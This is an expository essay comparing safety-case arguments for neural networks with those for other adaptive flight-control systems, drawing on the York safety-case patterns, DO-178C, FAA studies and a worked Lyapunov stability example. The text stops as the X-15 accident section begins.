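# Whether the safety argument for neural networks differs in kind from the argument for other adaptive systems

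## What is a safety argument, and which systems count as adaptive?

A safety argument is the reasoning that connects evidence about a system to the claim that the system is safe enough to use. Engineers write such arguments for aircraft, railways, nuclear plants and military equipment, and regulators read them before the equipment enters service. Most of the methods for writing them were developed for machines whose behaviour the designers had fixed in advance. An adaptive system is harder to argue about because feedback from data determines its behaviour or keeps changing it. Flight controllers that retune themselves after damage are adaptive systems, and so are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples.

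In work intended for NASA, Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues at the University of York (2007) asked how to argue that adaptive flight software is safe. *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* outlines top-level argument patterns for adaptive systems in general and leaves the differences between technologies to the lower levels. If that division holds, the safety argument for a neural network is a variant of one that engineers need anyway for self-tuning controllers; otherwise, neural networks need some reasoning that other adaptive systems don't. Deciding which is true requires a fairly exact account of what a safety argument contains and what "adaptive" means.

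### Claims, evidence and a small example

A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm, such as a control surface moving without a command. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In *Making the Implicit Explicit*, NASA's Holloway lists five parts of a good safety case. Claims are statements about properties the system should have, such as that its design eliminates a certain hazard. Evidence is known facts, such as test results, hazard logs, material properties and mathematical theorems. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claims. Context defines the terms and operating conditions. Assumptions are statements the argument relies on but does not prove. For example, an argument that addresses hazards one by one assumes that somebody has found all the credible ones.

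*Safety Case Patterns*, by Kelly and McDermid, gives a small example. Its main claim is that a control system is safe, and two further claims support it. The first is that the engineers have eliminated every identified hazard or made it sufficiently unlikely. Formal verification, which is mathematical proof about the design, rules out one of the three hazards. Fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that would cause it, puts the second hazard below one chance in a million per year and the third below one in a thousand. The other supporting claim is that the developers built the software using procedures strict enough for the hazards involved, with integrity level 4 for the primary protection system and the less demanding level 2 for the secondary one.

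Engineers often draw such an argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that originated at York in the early 1990s. *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines the symbols. A rectangle holds a claim, or "goal". A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how the lower goals together support the higher one. A circle, or "solution", refers to an item of evidence. Context has its own box, and ovals marked A or J hold assumptions or justifications, respectively. Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads attach the context. The arrows may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself. In the example, "Control System is Safe" is the top rectangle, the fault tree analysis is a circle at the bottom, and a justification beside the one-in-a-million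 target states that this is the limit for catastrophic hazards.

SCSC states that using the notation does not establish that an argument is true. The diagram does help a reader question specific claims, such as whether level 2 is enough for the secondary protection system. The benefit of safety cases is also unsettled. New systems in the British defence, nuclear and rail sectors need one before approval, yet Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, found the evidence for their value poor. They also take seriously the worry that confirmation bias leads people who set out to show that something is safe to overlook signs that it isn't.

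### Product, process and the aviation standards

Kelly and McDermid's example contains both of the main types of safety argument. The branch about hazards is a product argument, which reasons from what the system does, and the branch about integrity levels is a process argument, which reasons from how the system was developed. Most standards for safety-critical software favour process arguments. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly write in *Software Safety Arguments* that these standards prescribe development processes for each integrity level, and that developers show fitness for use primarily by appeal to the standard. In *On Software Certification*, Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford contrast this with the certification of a baby walker, where testers run precisely defined tests on the walker itself and measure the outcome.

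The main rulebook for airliner software mixes the two kinds of argument. *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, published by AdaCore, describes DO-178C as the primary document for certification authorities. It replaced the 1992 DO-178B in December 2011. Both versions sort software into five levels, with the strictest demands at Level A. When Holloway first classified the 71 Level A objectives in DO-178C, 21 seemed to belong in the primary argument that the software is correct, 36 in a second argument about how much confidence the first deserves, and 14 in the context. One of the 21 is that the executable code complies with the high-level requirements. A working procedure for reporting problems is among the 36, since software could be correct without one.

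Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* reconstructs the unstated reasoning for how a standard about correctness could deliver safety. Before anyone applies the standard, a separate safety process has to produce a complete set of requirements, including every requirement on which safety depends. The developers then show that the software meets these requirements, so if the set was complete, the software is safe. The standard also includes structural coverage analysis, which finds code that the requirements-based tests never ran, because code that implements no requirement might do something nobody intended.

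All of this depends on someone specifying the correct behaviour beforehand. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) explains that applicants for civil aviation certification must specify correct behaviour completely and verify it before operation. A system that learns in flight cannot meet that condition because its requirements are deliberately incomplete. As Rushby points out in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, it will acquire some of its behaviour after certification.

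Adaptive systems are also hard to test. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), observes that a parameter free to take any value within a range has infinitely many settings, so no test campaign can cover them all. The tester may not even know what output to expect, because the right answer depends on an internal state that the system has reached by learning. Rushby would have engineers ask which hazards the adaptive part could introduce and how the design controls them, rather than whether the learning component is "correct". A safety case can accommodate this approach because it sets out the claims and the reasoning, whereas DO-178B typically specifies only the evidence.

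### Two definitions of "adaptive"

Alexander and colleagues at York call a system adaptive if nobody could predict its behaviour from the initial software design, the current and recent inputs, and the condition of the hardware, including any failures. Responding to surroundings is not enough, since nearly every controller does that. A controller that adjusts its output to measured air pressure is not truly adaptive in their view, because engineers can state before operation what it will do.

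Wilkinson and colleagues define an adaptive system by its mechanism, as one that changes its behaviour through active feedback. It monitors its own performance against a goal, adjusts its parameters, and checks the effect of the adjustment. Under both criteria, predicting the system's performance requires knowing its learning history and not only its recent inputs, as the FAA study also notes.

Gain scheduling is the borderline case. A gain is a number that sets how strongly a controller reacts to an error. An aircraft needs different gains at different speeds, so engineers work out a table of them in advance, and the controller looks up the entry for the current speed. Its behaviour changes in flight, perhaps a good deal, but anyone with the table can predict it, and feedback about performance never refines the numbers, so gain scheduling fails both tests. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the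 Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, instead treats it as a partial implementation of adaptive control and reserves "truly adaptive" for systems with learning algorithms and on-line identification of the controlled machine. The label matters little for the safety argument. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that the standard methods of DO-178B and C can verify a gain-scheduled controller, because it has few states and the designers chose them in advance.

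The definitions differ on whether a system that learned during development and then stopped is adaptive. The FAA definition includes systems that use feedback during the design phase, even if engineers then freeze the result. Under the York definition, the answer depends on what "initial software design" covers. If it includes the numbers the system learned, the program is not adaptive, because anyone can run the finished program and see what it does with a given input. Rushby uses "adaptive" only for systems that can change their behaviour at run time, which excludes a system that has stopped learning.

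Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is not sharp, and they offer a second, less obvious definition that is closer to their purpose: adaptive systems are those for which conventional safety arguments could be misleading. This definition includes networks that have finished learning, which the narrower one excludes. A comparison of safety arguments needs a similarly broad definition, in which a system is adaptive if feedback from data determines or changes its behaviour, whether during development or in operation.

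Randomness is separate from adaptation. A program that runs several threads at once can give different outputs for the same input without having learned anything, and a network that has stopped learning will normally give exactly the same output each time it receives the same input. Wilkinson and colleagues stopped using the word "deterministic" for most of their study because it caused confusion.

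### What a neural network is, and why a perfect engine is not enough

A neural network is a mathematical function that developers assemble from many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs x₁ to xₙ by numbers called weights, w₁ to wₙ, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed curve φ:

output = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The curve is typically non-linear (S-shaped in the networks that Wilkinson and colleagues describe), which lets the network represent relationships that straight lines cannot. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. The weights are set by training rather than by hand. In the most common form of training, developers supply example inputs and the outputs they want, and an algorithm measures the error in the network's outputs. The algorithm then works backwards through the layers, adjusting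 each weight in the direction that reduces the error most steeply, and repeats the process until the error is acceptable. A part whose behaviour comes from this kind of training is called a learned component. If the developers fix the weights before the network enters service, it is a frozen network. If the weights keep changing in service, engineers call this online learning.

Alexander and colleagues divide such a program into an "engine" and a set of learned rules. The engine is the deterministic code that does the multiplying and adding, in effect an interpreter for whatever rules the weights encode. A competent team could develop it to Level A of DO-178B, and the resulting evidence would show that the code performs the arithmetic its designers specified. But with different weights, the same engine would fly the aircraft differently and might crash it, and the evidence would be the same.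 Structural coverage analysis helps little, because a few test inputs can run every line of the arithmetic whatever the weights are. In the York group's terms, the engineers would have verified the implementation of the network without validating its behaviour. For this reason, the group holds that the safety argument for an adaptive system must rest mainly on the product, with process arguments in support.

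Any program that reads its behaviour from a data file has the same gap to some extent. A gain-scheduled controller, for example, is an engine plus a table, and a flawless lookup routine does not protect against a bad table. But each entry in a gain table belongs to a known flight condition, and a reviewer can ask where the number came from, whereas a single weight in a network seldom has a meaning of its own. Wilkinson and colleagues found that it is often difficult or impossible to establish analytically how a network's structure relates to the process it represents, so engineers can connect the network to its requirements only by demonstrating how it behaves.

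### Sorting the systems

The systems whose safety arguments are worth comparing can be sorted by whether the adapting part is a neural network and whether adaptation stops before the system enters service.

| | Adaptation stops before service | Adaptation continues in service |
|---|---|---|
| **Neural network** | A fuel gauge: a network trained to estimate fuel quantity from tank sensors, then frozen | A flight-control network that learns in the air and compensates for wing damage |
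| **Other adaptive method** | A controller design that a genetic algorithm found, then fixed | Model reference adaptive control |

The two entries in the lower row need some explanation. A genetic algorithm starts with random candidate designs, scores each one, and produces new candidates by recombining and altering old ones, favouring those that scored best. It stops when some candidate is good enough. Wilkinson and colleagues thought such algorithms very unlikely to find a use in civil airborne systems, because a random search can never guarantee a result. They allowed that a genetic algorithm might propose designs during development for engineers to check, perhaps much as they would check a frozen network.

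A model reference adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters while the aircraft is operating. A mathematical model computes how the aircraft should respond to each command, and the controller compares this with the actual response and adjusts its parameters to reduce the difference. This makes it adaptive in the ordinary engineering sense, with or without a neural network. If a neural network makes the adjustments, the controller belongs in the upper row.

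Comparisons between neural networks and other adaptive systems often involve systems that differ in two ways. If the safety arguments for a frozen image classifier and a self-tuning autopilot differ, the difference might come from the classifier's neural network or from the fact that the autopilot is still adapting while people depend on it. A fair test of whether neural networks are special compares systems within one column of the table.

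### Difference in kind and difference in degree

Any two safety arguments differ somewhere, so we need a test for whether they differ in kind. They do if one needs an inference, or a type of evidence, that has no counterpart in the other. If both make the same inferences but one has weaker evidence for them, they differ only in degree. For example, engineers might argue that two new controllers are safe by running each beside a trusted one and comparing the outputs, for ten thousand hours with the first and fifty with the second. The second argument is much weaker, but the difference is one of degree because both arguments make the same inference, and more hours of comparison would strengthen the second.

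Whether two safety arguments differ in kind depends on how finely one describes their steps. At the level of "the engineers have controlled all identified hazards", all safety cases look alike. In enough detail, each is different. For a Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain events by conditional probabilities, Alexander and colleagues expect the lowest-level arguments to concern the numbers in its probability tables, a topic that never arises for an autopilot. Arguments on different topics should still count as the same kind if an engineer working on either system could use the same form of reasoning to get from evidence to claim.

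By this test, the safety argument for a neural network differs in kind from the argument for hand-written software. With ordinary code, a reviewer can take a requirement, find the lines that implement it, and reason from what those lines do. With a network, this step is often unavailable because no identifiable set of weights implements the requirement, and more testing does not restore it. However, a design produced by a genetic algorithm may be just as hard to trace, in which case the missing step distinguishes both systems from hand-written code but not from each other.

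## How much of the argument is the same for every adaptive system?

Alexander and colleagues at York built their general outline from two principles, five assumptions and five pairs of alternative strategies. Its running example is a drone with a damaged wing. The outline's value depends on where the arguments for two different controllers diverge, and on whether the part they share contains anything that wouldn't apply equally to a lift or a railway signal.

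### Regions, principles and assumptions

The York group divides a drone's possible behaviour in flight into three regions. In the normal region, everything works. In the abnormal but safe region, something is wrong, such as a failed sensor, but the aircraft stays under control. All other behaviour is unsafe. A drone that has lost part of a wing no longer responds to commands as its designers expected, and a conventional controller may lose control of it by sending commands that suit the intact aircraft. An adaptive controller can learn the new response and so bring some of these cases back into the abnormal but safe region.

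One of the two principles is the core claim that this benefit comes without any increase in risk. The other is that product arguments take priority over process arguments.

"Without any increase" needs a baseline, so the group assumes that engineers could obtain safe, normal behaviour by conventional means. The drone doesn't have to carry a conventional controller, but a standard control model has to exist for comparison. The group also assumes that adaptation is valuable mainly because it shrinks the unsafe region, though in a footnote it asks NASA whether better control or manoeuvrability might count as well. Classical safety analysis, including statistical methods, will not work in every part of the flight envelope, so some of the argument has to be non-standard. Some damage is too severe for any controller to handle. The group calls this an extreme loss of capability, and the claims about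 safe bounds do not cover it.

The group's remaining assumption is that limits must apply to the motion of the whole aircraft, or at least that a limiter working at that level can overrule the limits on single actuators. Some airliners restrict how long an actuator may run at its maximum rate. On a damaged drone, a restriction like this could block the unusual control movements that would save it. The group did not consider itself competent to judge whether a drone can know enough about its own trajectory to apply whole-aircraft limits, and asked NASA for guidance.

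### Five choices

Within this framework, engineers choose between alternatives on five questions.

| Question | One strategy | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| What level of risk is acceptable? | At least as safe as a conventional system | Risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| How do engineers validate the controller? | Back-to-back comparison with conventional control | Evidence that its own handling is adequate |
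| What keeps the aircraft within safe bounds? | The design of the controller | A monitor that corrects the controller's commands |
| When does the system adapt? | In operation (online) | During development (offline) |
| How does it respond when conditions change? | It detects the change and switches mode | It copes without detecting the change |

To argue that the adaptive system is at least as safe as a conventional one, engineers have to show that it behaves the same as the conventional one in ordinary flight and in every abnormal situation the conventional one can handle. Small differences are allowed if they don't materially affect safe flight. Engineers also have to show that the adaptive system is safe in some situations where the conventional one is not. Finally, the machinery for coping with damage must not make undamaged flight riskier. The group listed this last condition as an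 assumption but thought it might belong among the goals.

The standard of "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, is common in British safety work. To meet it, engineers argue that the risk is tolerable, that reducing it further would cost more than the reduction is worth, and that only adaptation can provide the benefit. None of these claims requires the new controller to match a conventional one on every manoeuvre, although the group thinks this standard also implies the condition about undamaged flight.

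For validation, back-to-back comparison suits the two safe regions, where a trusted controller exists. Where only the adaptive controller can fly the drone, and adaptation therefore starts to be beneficial, there is nothing to compare it with, and even a team committed to comparison has to switch to simulating hypothetical damage. The alternative is to judge the controller by its own handling qualities, ideally with evidence that accumulates during development. The group gives two examples. The developers of a proposed fuel gauge planned to control a network's training statistically, so that they could put an upper bound on its error. If a search algorithm chooses the controller design, engineers might instead trust the function that scores the candidates, which is usually deterministic and explicitly defines a good design. The same strategy of using evidence from development therefore applies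 to both a trained network and a design found by search. The group warned, however, that testing and simulation might not be enough to validate an adaptive controller.

To keep the aircraft within bounds, a monitor has to recognise when the aircraft is departing from its intended motion and change the commands enough to correct this. The group suggested that a classical controller, with the adaptive technology in the monitor, might be best. Such a monitor would need high authority over the aircraft, which could complicate certification so much that built-in bounds would be preferable.

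An offline design can handle the failures and damage that its developers thought of, plus cases in between if the network interpolates well. An online design should handle whatever actually happens, though the group calls this a hypothesis. To argue that an offline design is safe, engineers validate the controller and show that the software implements it correctly. If the controller adapts in flight, they must also show that adaptation doesn't compromise safety in the regions that were already safe, that it accommodates as much damage as possible, and that continued adaptation cannot corrupt the functions for normal control.

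The last choice arises because drones generally cannot sense damage directly. A system that switches modes has to infer from signs such as a stall or excessive yaw that the aircraft is leaving the region of safe control, early enough to act and with few false alarms, since the damage-control mode could be dangerous on a healthy aircraft. The alternative is a controller with enough authority to correct whatever it senses without determining whether anything has broken. This looks more robust against sensor failures, unless the aircraft needs the same sensors to fly anyway.

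### One branch, two drones

Suppose that two identical drones lose the outer part of the left wing. Both have the same fixed controller, plus an adaptive part that adds a correction to its commands. Wilkinson and colleagues call this arrangement adaptive augmentation. Both adaptive parts learn in flight by comparing the drone's response with that of a reference model. In drone G, the correction is a simple sum:

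correction = k₁ × roll rate + k₂ × sideslip angle + k₃ × commanded roll

Sideslip is the angle at which the aircraft slides sideways through the air. The adaptive part adjusts the three gains k₁, k₂ and k₃. In drone N, the same three quantities go into a small neural network, and the adaptive part adjusts a few hundred weights.

One branch of the York argument, filled in for wing damage, might then run as follows:

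1. Adaptation brings a benefit without increasing risk.
2. The drone is at least as safe as it would be with the fixed controller alone.
3. It remains controllable after some wing damage that would defeat the fixed controller.
4. It does so in simulations of credible and challenging damage.
5. Whatever the adaptive part learns in flight, including after damage that nobody simulated, leaves the drone controllable.

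The two arguments are identical down to the simulations. Engineers could use the same simulator, damage scenarios and pass marks for both drones. They could also score both as the York group suggests, by how far each drone gets from the limits of conventional control towards an extreme loss of capability, although the group doubts this has a simple measure.

The arguments differ at claim 5. For drone G, an engineer can explain k₂ as the extra correction for each degree of sideslip. It therefore makes sense to ask which ranges of the three gains keep the aircraft stable and to program the controller never to leave them. Wilkinson and colleagues started from such a requirement for their own example controller. For drone N, no single weight has a comparable meaning, so the engineers have no obvious range to enforce and need evidence about the function that all the weights compute together. They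 might limit the size of the network's total correction, or measure whether the weights have settled. The FAA study included a measure of the second kind among its techniques, but it left to future research whether formal methods could show that a network is stable under all normal and abnormal inputs. It did recommend L1 adaptive control, a design method with proven stability.

Drone G may be difficult too, so the contrast is less stark than it sounds. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that if adaptation sets a controller's parameters directly, it may be infeasible to establish bounds on those parameters or a baseline to return to when adaptation fails. The two versions of claim 5 also have the same form, which is that the learned numbers stay within a set for which the aircraft is safe. The drones' arguments differ in degree if engineers can describe such a set for the weights, or if a limit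 on the output can serve the same purpose, and in kind if nothing can serve that purpose for a network.

### Goals written for neural networks

The York outline started from adaptive systems in general, whereas an earlier paper, Kurd and Kelly's *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), started from neural networks. It supports one top-level goal with four criteria meant to cover most types of network. If neural networks needed a separate argument from the top down, the goal and criteria should fit other adaptive systems poorly.

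| Goal for the neural network | Nearest part of the York outline | Does it apply to any adaptive system? |
|---|---|---|
| It is acceptably safe for a specified function | Core claim and acceptable risk | Yes, unchanged |
| It correctly represents the desired function | Validation | The claim does, but the preferred evidence does not |
| Its observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable | Adaptation must not compromise existing safe behaviour | Only after rewording |
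| It tolerates faults in its inputs | No direct counterpart | Yes, unchanged |
| It does not create hazardous outputs | Safe bounds | Yes, unchanged |

Three of the five goals apply unchanged to other adaptive systems. The goal about faulty inputs requires the system to detect and suppress inputs outside the specified set, or to handle them safely. Any controller with sensors could need this, and Kurd and Kelly regard it as optional, depending on the application. The goal about hazardous outputs also applies, but their definition of "hazardous" as outside a specified set works better for a fuel gauge than for a damaged drone. A large rudder movement might be dangerous on an intact aircraft and necessary on a damaged one, which is why the York group wanted limits on the motion of the whole aircraft.

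Repeatability is harder to apply. Kurd and Kelly require that learning never spoil a previously valid response, and that the network not forget earlier examples as it adapts to a changing environment. Taken literally, this would rule out both drones, since a command that was correct before the wing broke may be wrong afterwards. The requirement generally doesn't suit systems that adapt in flight, with or without a network. Kurd and Kelly also suggest a weaker version that would suit either drone, in which learning has to respect behavioural constraints from hazard analysis.

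The split at claim 5 reappears in the goal about representing the desired function. The goal itself is ordinary validation, but Kurd and Kelly want engineers to support it by analysing the network's internal structure to find out what its neurons and weights do. They think studying the outputs for chosen inputs is not enough, because it leaves the network a black box. Drone G's engineers get this internal view with almost no extra work because they wrote the formula. Kurd and Kelly hoped that suitable architectures, such as modular networks, would give each parameter a meaningful description. If so, the difficulty comes from particular network designs, not from neural networks in general.

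Kurd and Kelly intend neural networks for cases where conventional software cannot provide the desired advantages, and York's ALARP claims include a similar condition, so the two schemes match even in this detail. But their agreement is weak independent confirmation because Kelly worked on both.

### What the outline rests on

Patterns normally summarise experience. Kelly and McDermid developed the idea after noticing that engineers kept reusing the same approaches to arguing safety. In 2007 the York group had no safety cases for adaptive flight control to learn from, so it worked from first principles. It called its patterns tentative and thought it "highly improbable" that all of them would hold up over time. It did not try to join them into a complete argument, because too much would depend on the design of each system.

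A follow-up report of October 2007, *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software: Safety Case Patterns*, developed the outline into patterns, with Kurd now among its authors. *Safety Case Patterns: Theory and Applications* (Denney and Pai, 2015) lists ten patterns from the report, including "At least as safe", "Safe adaptation", "Determining unsafe adaptations" and "Behavioral vs. model-building adaptation". None of the ten names refers to neural networks, even though Kurd had specialised in them.

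The FAA study seems to have reached the opposite conclusion. Wilkinson and colleagues classified adaptive systems by purpose (control, monitoring or planning), by where and how often they adapt, and by how they learn, and concluded that the systems are too diverse for it to be feasible to assess software assurance requirements generically. So they worked through a single example, a flight controller that calculates new parameters on board but uses them only after a trigger such as a pilot's command or a failure. They excluded genetic algorithms and self-modifying programs, which seemed extremely difficult to model, and systems that finish their training before service.

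This conflicts with the York outline less than it seems to. Wilkinson and colleagues found it infeasible to determine how the software objectives of DO-178C apply to adaptive systems in general, and the York outline leaves questions at that level to be answered for each technology. At the system level, they recommend a structured safety case and expect their advice to hold for a wider variety of systems than the one they studied. They also set five safety objectives for their example. The adaptive algorithm should be stable and settle on a solution, which engineers establish during development and the system checks again in flight. It should take control only when appropriate, cause no dangerous jolt when it switches on or off, and not adapt to noise. One of the suggested techniques involves neural networks, but none of the objectives mentions them. The FAA verdict therefore supports York's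 division between levels, but it also implies that a generic argument leaves much of the work undone.

York's baseline is probably a more serious restriction. The claim that a new system is at least as safe as a conventional one assumes that engineers could build the conventional one. For flight control they can, whether or not the new controller is neural. But developers often choose a network because, as Wilkinson and colleagues note, deriving a mathematical model by hand may be prohibitively difficult or impossible. A network that recognises obstacles in camera images may have no conventional counterpart good enough to serve as a benchmark. Without a benchmark, engineers have to argue from the network's own performance, even for ordinary conditions. McDermid, one of the York authors, has since taken a position that allows for this. *The Safety of Autonomy*, by McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues,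 argues that autonomy does not subvert existing safety processes but that engineers must supplement them, especially where machine learning handles perception and decision-making.

### Would the shared part fit any system at all?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still call the resemblance trivial. Suppose a railway replaces its air brakes with electric ones. The new brakes should bring a benefit without adding risk. They should match the old ones in ordinary use, which engineers can check by back-to-back comparison, and something should keep the braking force within safe bounds. This argument doesn't depend on adaptation, so we learn little about neural networks from the fact that it fits both drones.

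Other work from York gives the sceptic some support. In *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins and Kelly describe claims they would expect in any software safety case. In *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues observe that engineers typically bound the behaviour of control functions in safety-critical software to prevent known hazards, so bounds are not special to adaptive systems either.

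The later history of the York patterns supports the same conclusion. Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz (2017), in *Assurance Case Patterns On-line Catalogue*, examined 31 sources in detail and kept 45 patterns, rejecting those that were specific to one domain and came with no indication of how to apply them elsewhere. Eleven of the 45 come from York's follow-up report, and nine of those eleven have names that don't refer to adaptation. Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz then tried the catalogue on an existing safety case of about 750 elements for a pain-relief pump and introduced three patterns, none of them from the follow-up report.

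A Norwegian pattern language similarly dropped "adaptive" from its name. In 2011, Hauge and Stølen proposed it as SACS, for Safe Adaptive Control Software, in *Towards Patterns for Handling Safety Critical Adaptive Control Software*, which cited the York patterns. By the time of Hauge (2014), in *SaCS*, the name stood for Safe Control Systems, and the case studies were a nuclear power plant's control system and a railway interlocking, which prevents conflicting train movements.

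A general argument can still be useful if it exposes missing evidence. In *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues (2011) applied generic patterns in two real-world case studies and judged them partly by whether they revealed deficits in assurance. The York outline would do well on this criterion in some cases. For example, a team with ten thousand hours of matching results from undamaged flight would find that it had no evidence for the claims about damage, and perhaps none for those about false alarms. So the outline has some use, but this doesn't quite answer the sceptic, because a good checklist for new brakes would also expose missing evidence.

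The claims about online adaptation are a better answer, since the brake engineers don't need them. Hauge and Stølen set out the reasoning most clearly. Their format requires a precondition for adapting, a postcondition that guarantees safety, and an explanation of why a system that meets the precondition will always meet the postcondition after it adapts. This resembles a proof by induction. If the system is safe when it enters service, and no adaptation can make a safe system unsafe, then it remains safe however many times it adapts. Engineers must also ensure that the system meets the precondition before each adaptation. They need this argument for both drones, but not for a conventional controller, which doesn't adapt in flight.

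Hauge and Stølen also identify a case where part of the York argument fails. If designers add adaptation to improve performance, they can argue at most that safety is no worse, not that it has improved. This is presumably why York's follow-up has one pattern for improved safety and another for maintained safety. The restriction depends on the purpose of the adaptation, so it would apply equally to gains and weights.

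Much less of this answer applies to systems that stop adapting before service. The York group says that its offline strategy "degenerates" into validation plus the necessary verification, and the brake engineers need both too. York's shared argument is therefore informative about a network that learns in flight, which needs the same step-by-step guarantee as any other online controller. For a frozen network, the shared argument contains little that a safety case for conventional software would lack, so the fact that other adaptive systems share it is weak evidence that the whole safety argument is the same.

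## How is a controller that adapts during operation argued to be safe?

The safety argument for a system that adapts in service depends on the claim that no adjustment makes a safe system unsafe. Control engineers could support this claim, at least for stability, long before neural networks were used in flight. They look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that provably never increases while the controller adapts. An example with a single adjustable gain shows how such a proof works and what the rest of the safety case must still establish.

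### A stability proof for one gain

In model reference adaptive control, a constant called the adaptation gain, γ, sets how fast the controller changes its gains to bring the actual response closer to that of the reference model. Designers usually derive the rule for changing the gains from the stability proof, by writing down a Lyapunov function and then choosing a rule that keeps it from rising.

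Suppose the state of the machine is a single number x, such as the deviation from level flight, which should be zero. It changes according to

dx/dt = ax + u

where u is the control and a is a constant that the designers don't know. If a is positive, deviations grow on their own. The controller applies u = −kx and adjusts k by the rule

dk/dt = γx²

The reference response here is for x to die away as dx/dt = −x, which would require k = a + 1. Nobody can program that value without knowing a, but it can still appear in the proof. Let

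V = x²/2 + (k − a − 1)²/(2γ)

The first term measures the deviation and the second measures how far the gain is from its ideal value. Differentiating V and substituting the two rules gives

dV/dt = (a − k)x² + (k − a − 1)x² = −x²

The unknown a cancels, so V never rises, whatever a is and however many adjustments the controller makes. This keeps both x and k bounded. V also cannot fall below zero, so the total area under the curve of x² is at most the starting value of V, and x must approach zero. The proof doesn't show that k reaches a + 1, and k generally won't.

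### How far a stable system can stray

Let a = 2 and start with x = 1 and k = 0. Dividing one rule by the other eliminates time and leaves

x² = 1 + (4k − k²)/γ

The deviation x peaks at k = 2, when the gain has just caught up with the deviation's natural growth. Its peak value is √(1 + 4/γ), or about 2.24 for γ = 1 and 1.18 for γ = 10. If the aircraft breaks up at x = 2, the slower controller (γ = 1) destroys it, although the stability proof is correct for both.

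| Adaptation gain γ | Peak of x | Limit on x implied by V | Final gain k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 3.16 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.38 | 5.74 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 12.20 |

The Lyapunov function does imply a limit on x, since x²/2 can never exceed the starting value of V. But that starting value depends on a, which is unknown, so engineers can't calculate the limit without an upper bound on a. If they can show that a is at most 3, for instance, then keeping x below 1.5 from the same starting point requires γ to be at least 7.2. Evidence for that bound on a has to come from aerodynamics and damage studies.

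Wilkinson and colleagues point out that American airworthiness rules describe stability in terms of the aircraft's visible behavior. For example, short-period oscillations must be heavily damped, which typically means they become negligible within one cycle. A proof that x eventually dies away does not establish that the oscillations are damped this quickly.

### Noise, delay and dynamics that nobody modelled

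Faster adaptation leaves k higher, as the last column of the table shows, and k can't come back down because x² is never negative. This is a problem with making γ very large, even though the other columns might make that look attractive.

Suppose the actuator responds a quarter of a second late, a delay the proof does not cover. With a = 2, a fixed gain keeps the system stable only if it lies between 2 and about 5.07. Above that range, each correction arrives so late that it amplifies the next swing. The system would therefore remain stable with a gain of 4.24 but not with 5.74. An adaptive controller whose gain crosses the upper limit cannot bring it back down, because the growing oscillation raises k further.

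Measurement noise can push the gain k past 5.07 in calm flight, when the controller has nothing useful to learn. If rapid sensor noise has a typical size of 0.1, k rises by about 0.01γ per second even when x is zero. With γ = 1, a gain that had settled at 4.24 would pass 5.07 after about 84 seconds.

Real controllers have versions of these problems. Jacklin reports that high adaptation gains often produce high-frequency oscillations in the tracking error, especially with noisy signals, and that engineers can usually find a compromise between high and low gains only in high-fidelity simulation. *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, explains that once control is good, the commands hardly change, so a learning algorithm that tries to relate commands to responses fits the noise instead. Engineers can pause the learning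 or add small disturbances to keep the data informative, but both fixes are hard to verify analytically.

In the 1980s, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues raised a general objection to relying on stability proofs for adaptive controllers. They took algorithms that had such proofs and added fast, well-damped dynamics that designers normally ignore to the machine being controlled. A sinusoidal command or a small persistent disturbance could then drive the system unstable. The proofs were mathematically sound, but the machine no longer satisfied their assumptions. Every aircraft has some such dynamics in its flexing structure, actuators and computers.

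One response is to add a term that steadily pulls the gain back towards zero, which engineers call leakage or σ-modification. In the example, the rule becomes dk/dt = γ(x² − σk). The gain can now fall as well as rise, but x no longer decays to zero. With σ = 0.01, it settles at about 0.14. The designers give up a proof of convergence under ideal conditions to get a proof of boundedness under more realistic ones. Most of the later proofs for neural networks involve the same trade-off.

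L1 adaptive control is a more ambitious response. The controller estimates the unknown effects very quickly, but a low-pass filter removes the fast part of the resulting correction before it reaches the actuator. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend the method because it separates robustness from the speed of adaptation, so designers can make adaptation as fast as the hardware allows without reducing the tolerance to delay. Hovakimyan, who helped to develop it, presents this separation alongside the verification problem and cites flight tests with piloted aircraft. However, the controller can't cancel disturbances that are too fast for the filter to let through. The guarantees also still need bounds on the size of the unknown effects, which engineers have to justify just as they have to justify "a is at most 3".

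### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft. The pilot selected the control gains in two of the three aircraft, but the third, X-15-3, had the MH-96 adaptive flight control system, which adjusted them automatically. It crashed on 15 November 1967, killing Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr et al., 2014) describes this as the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

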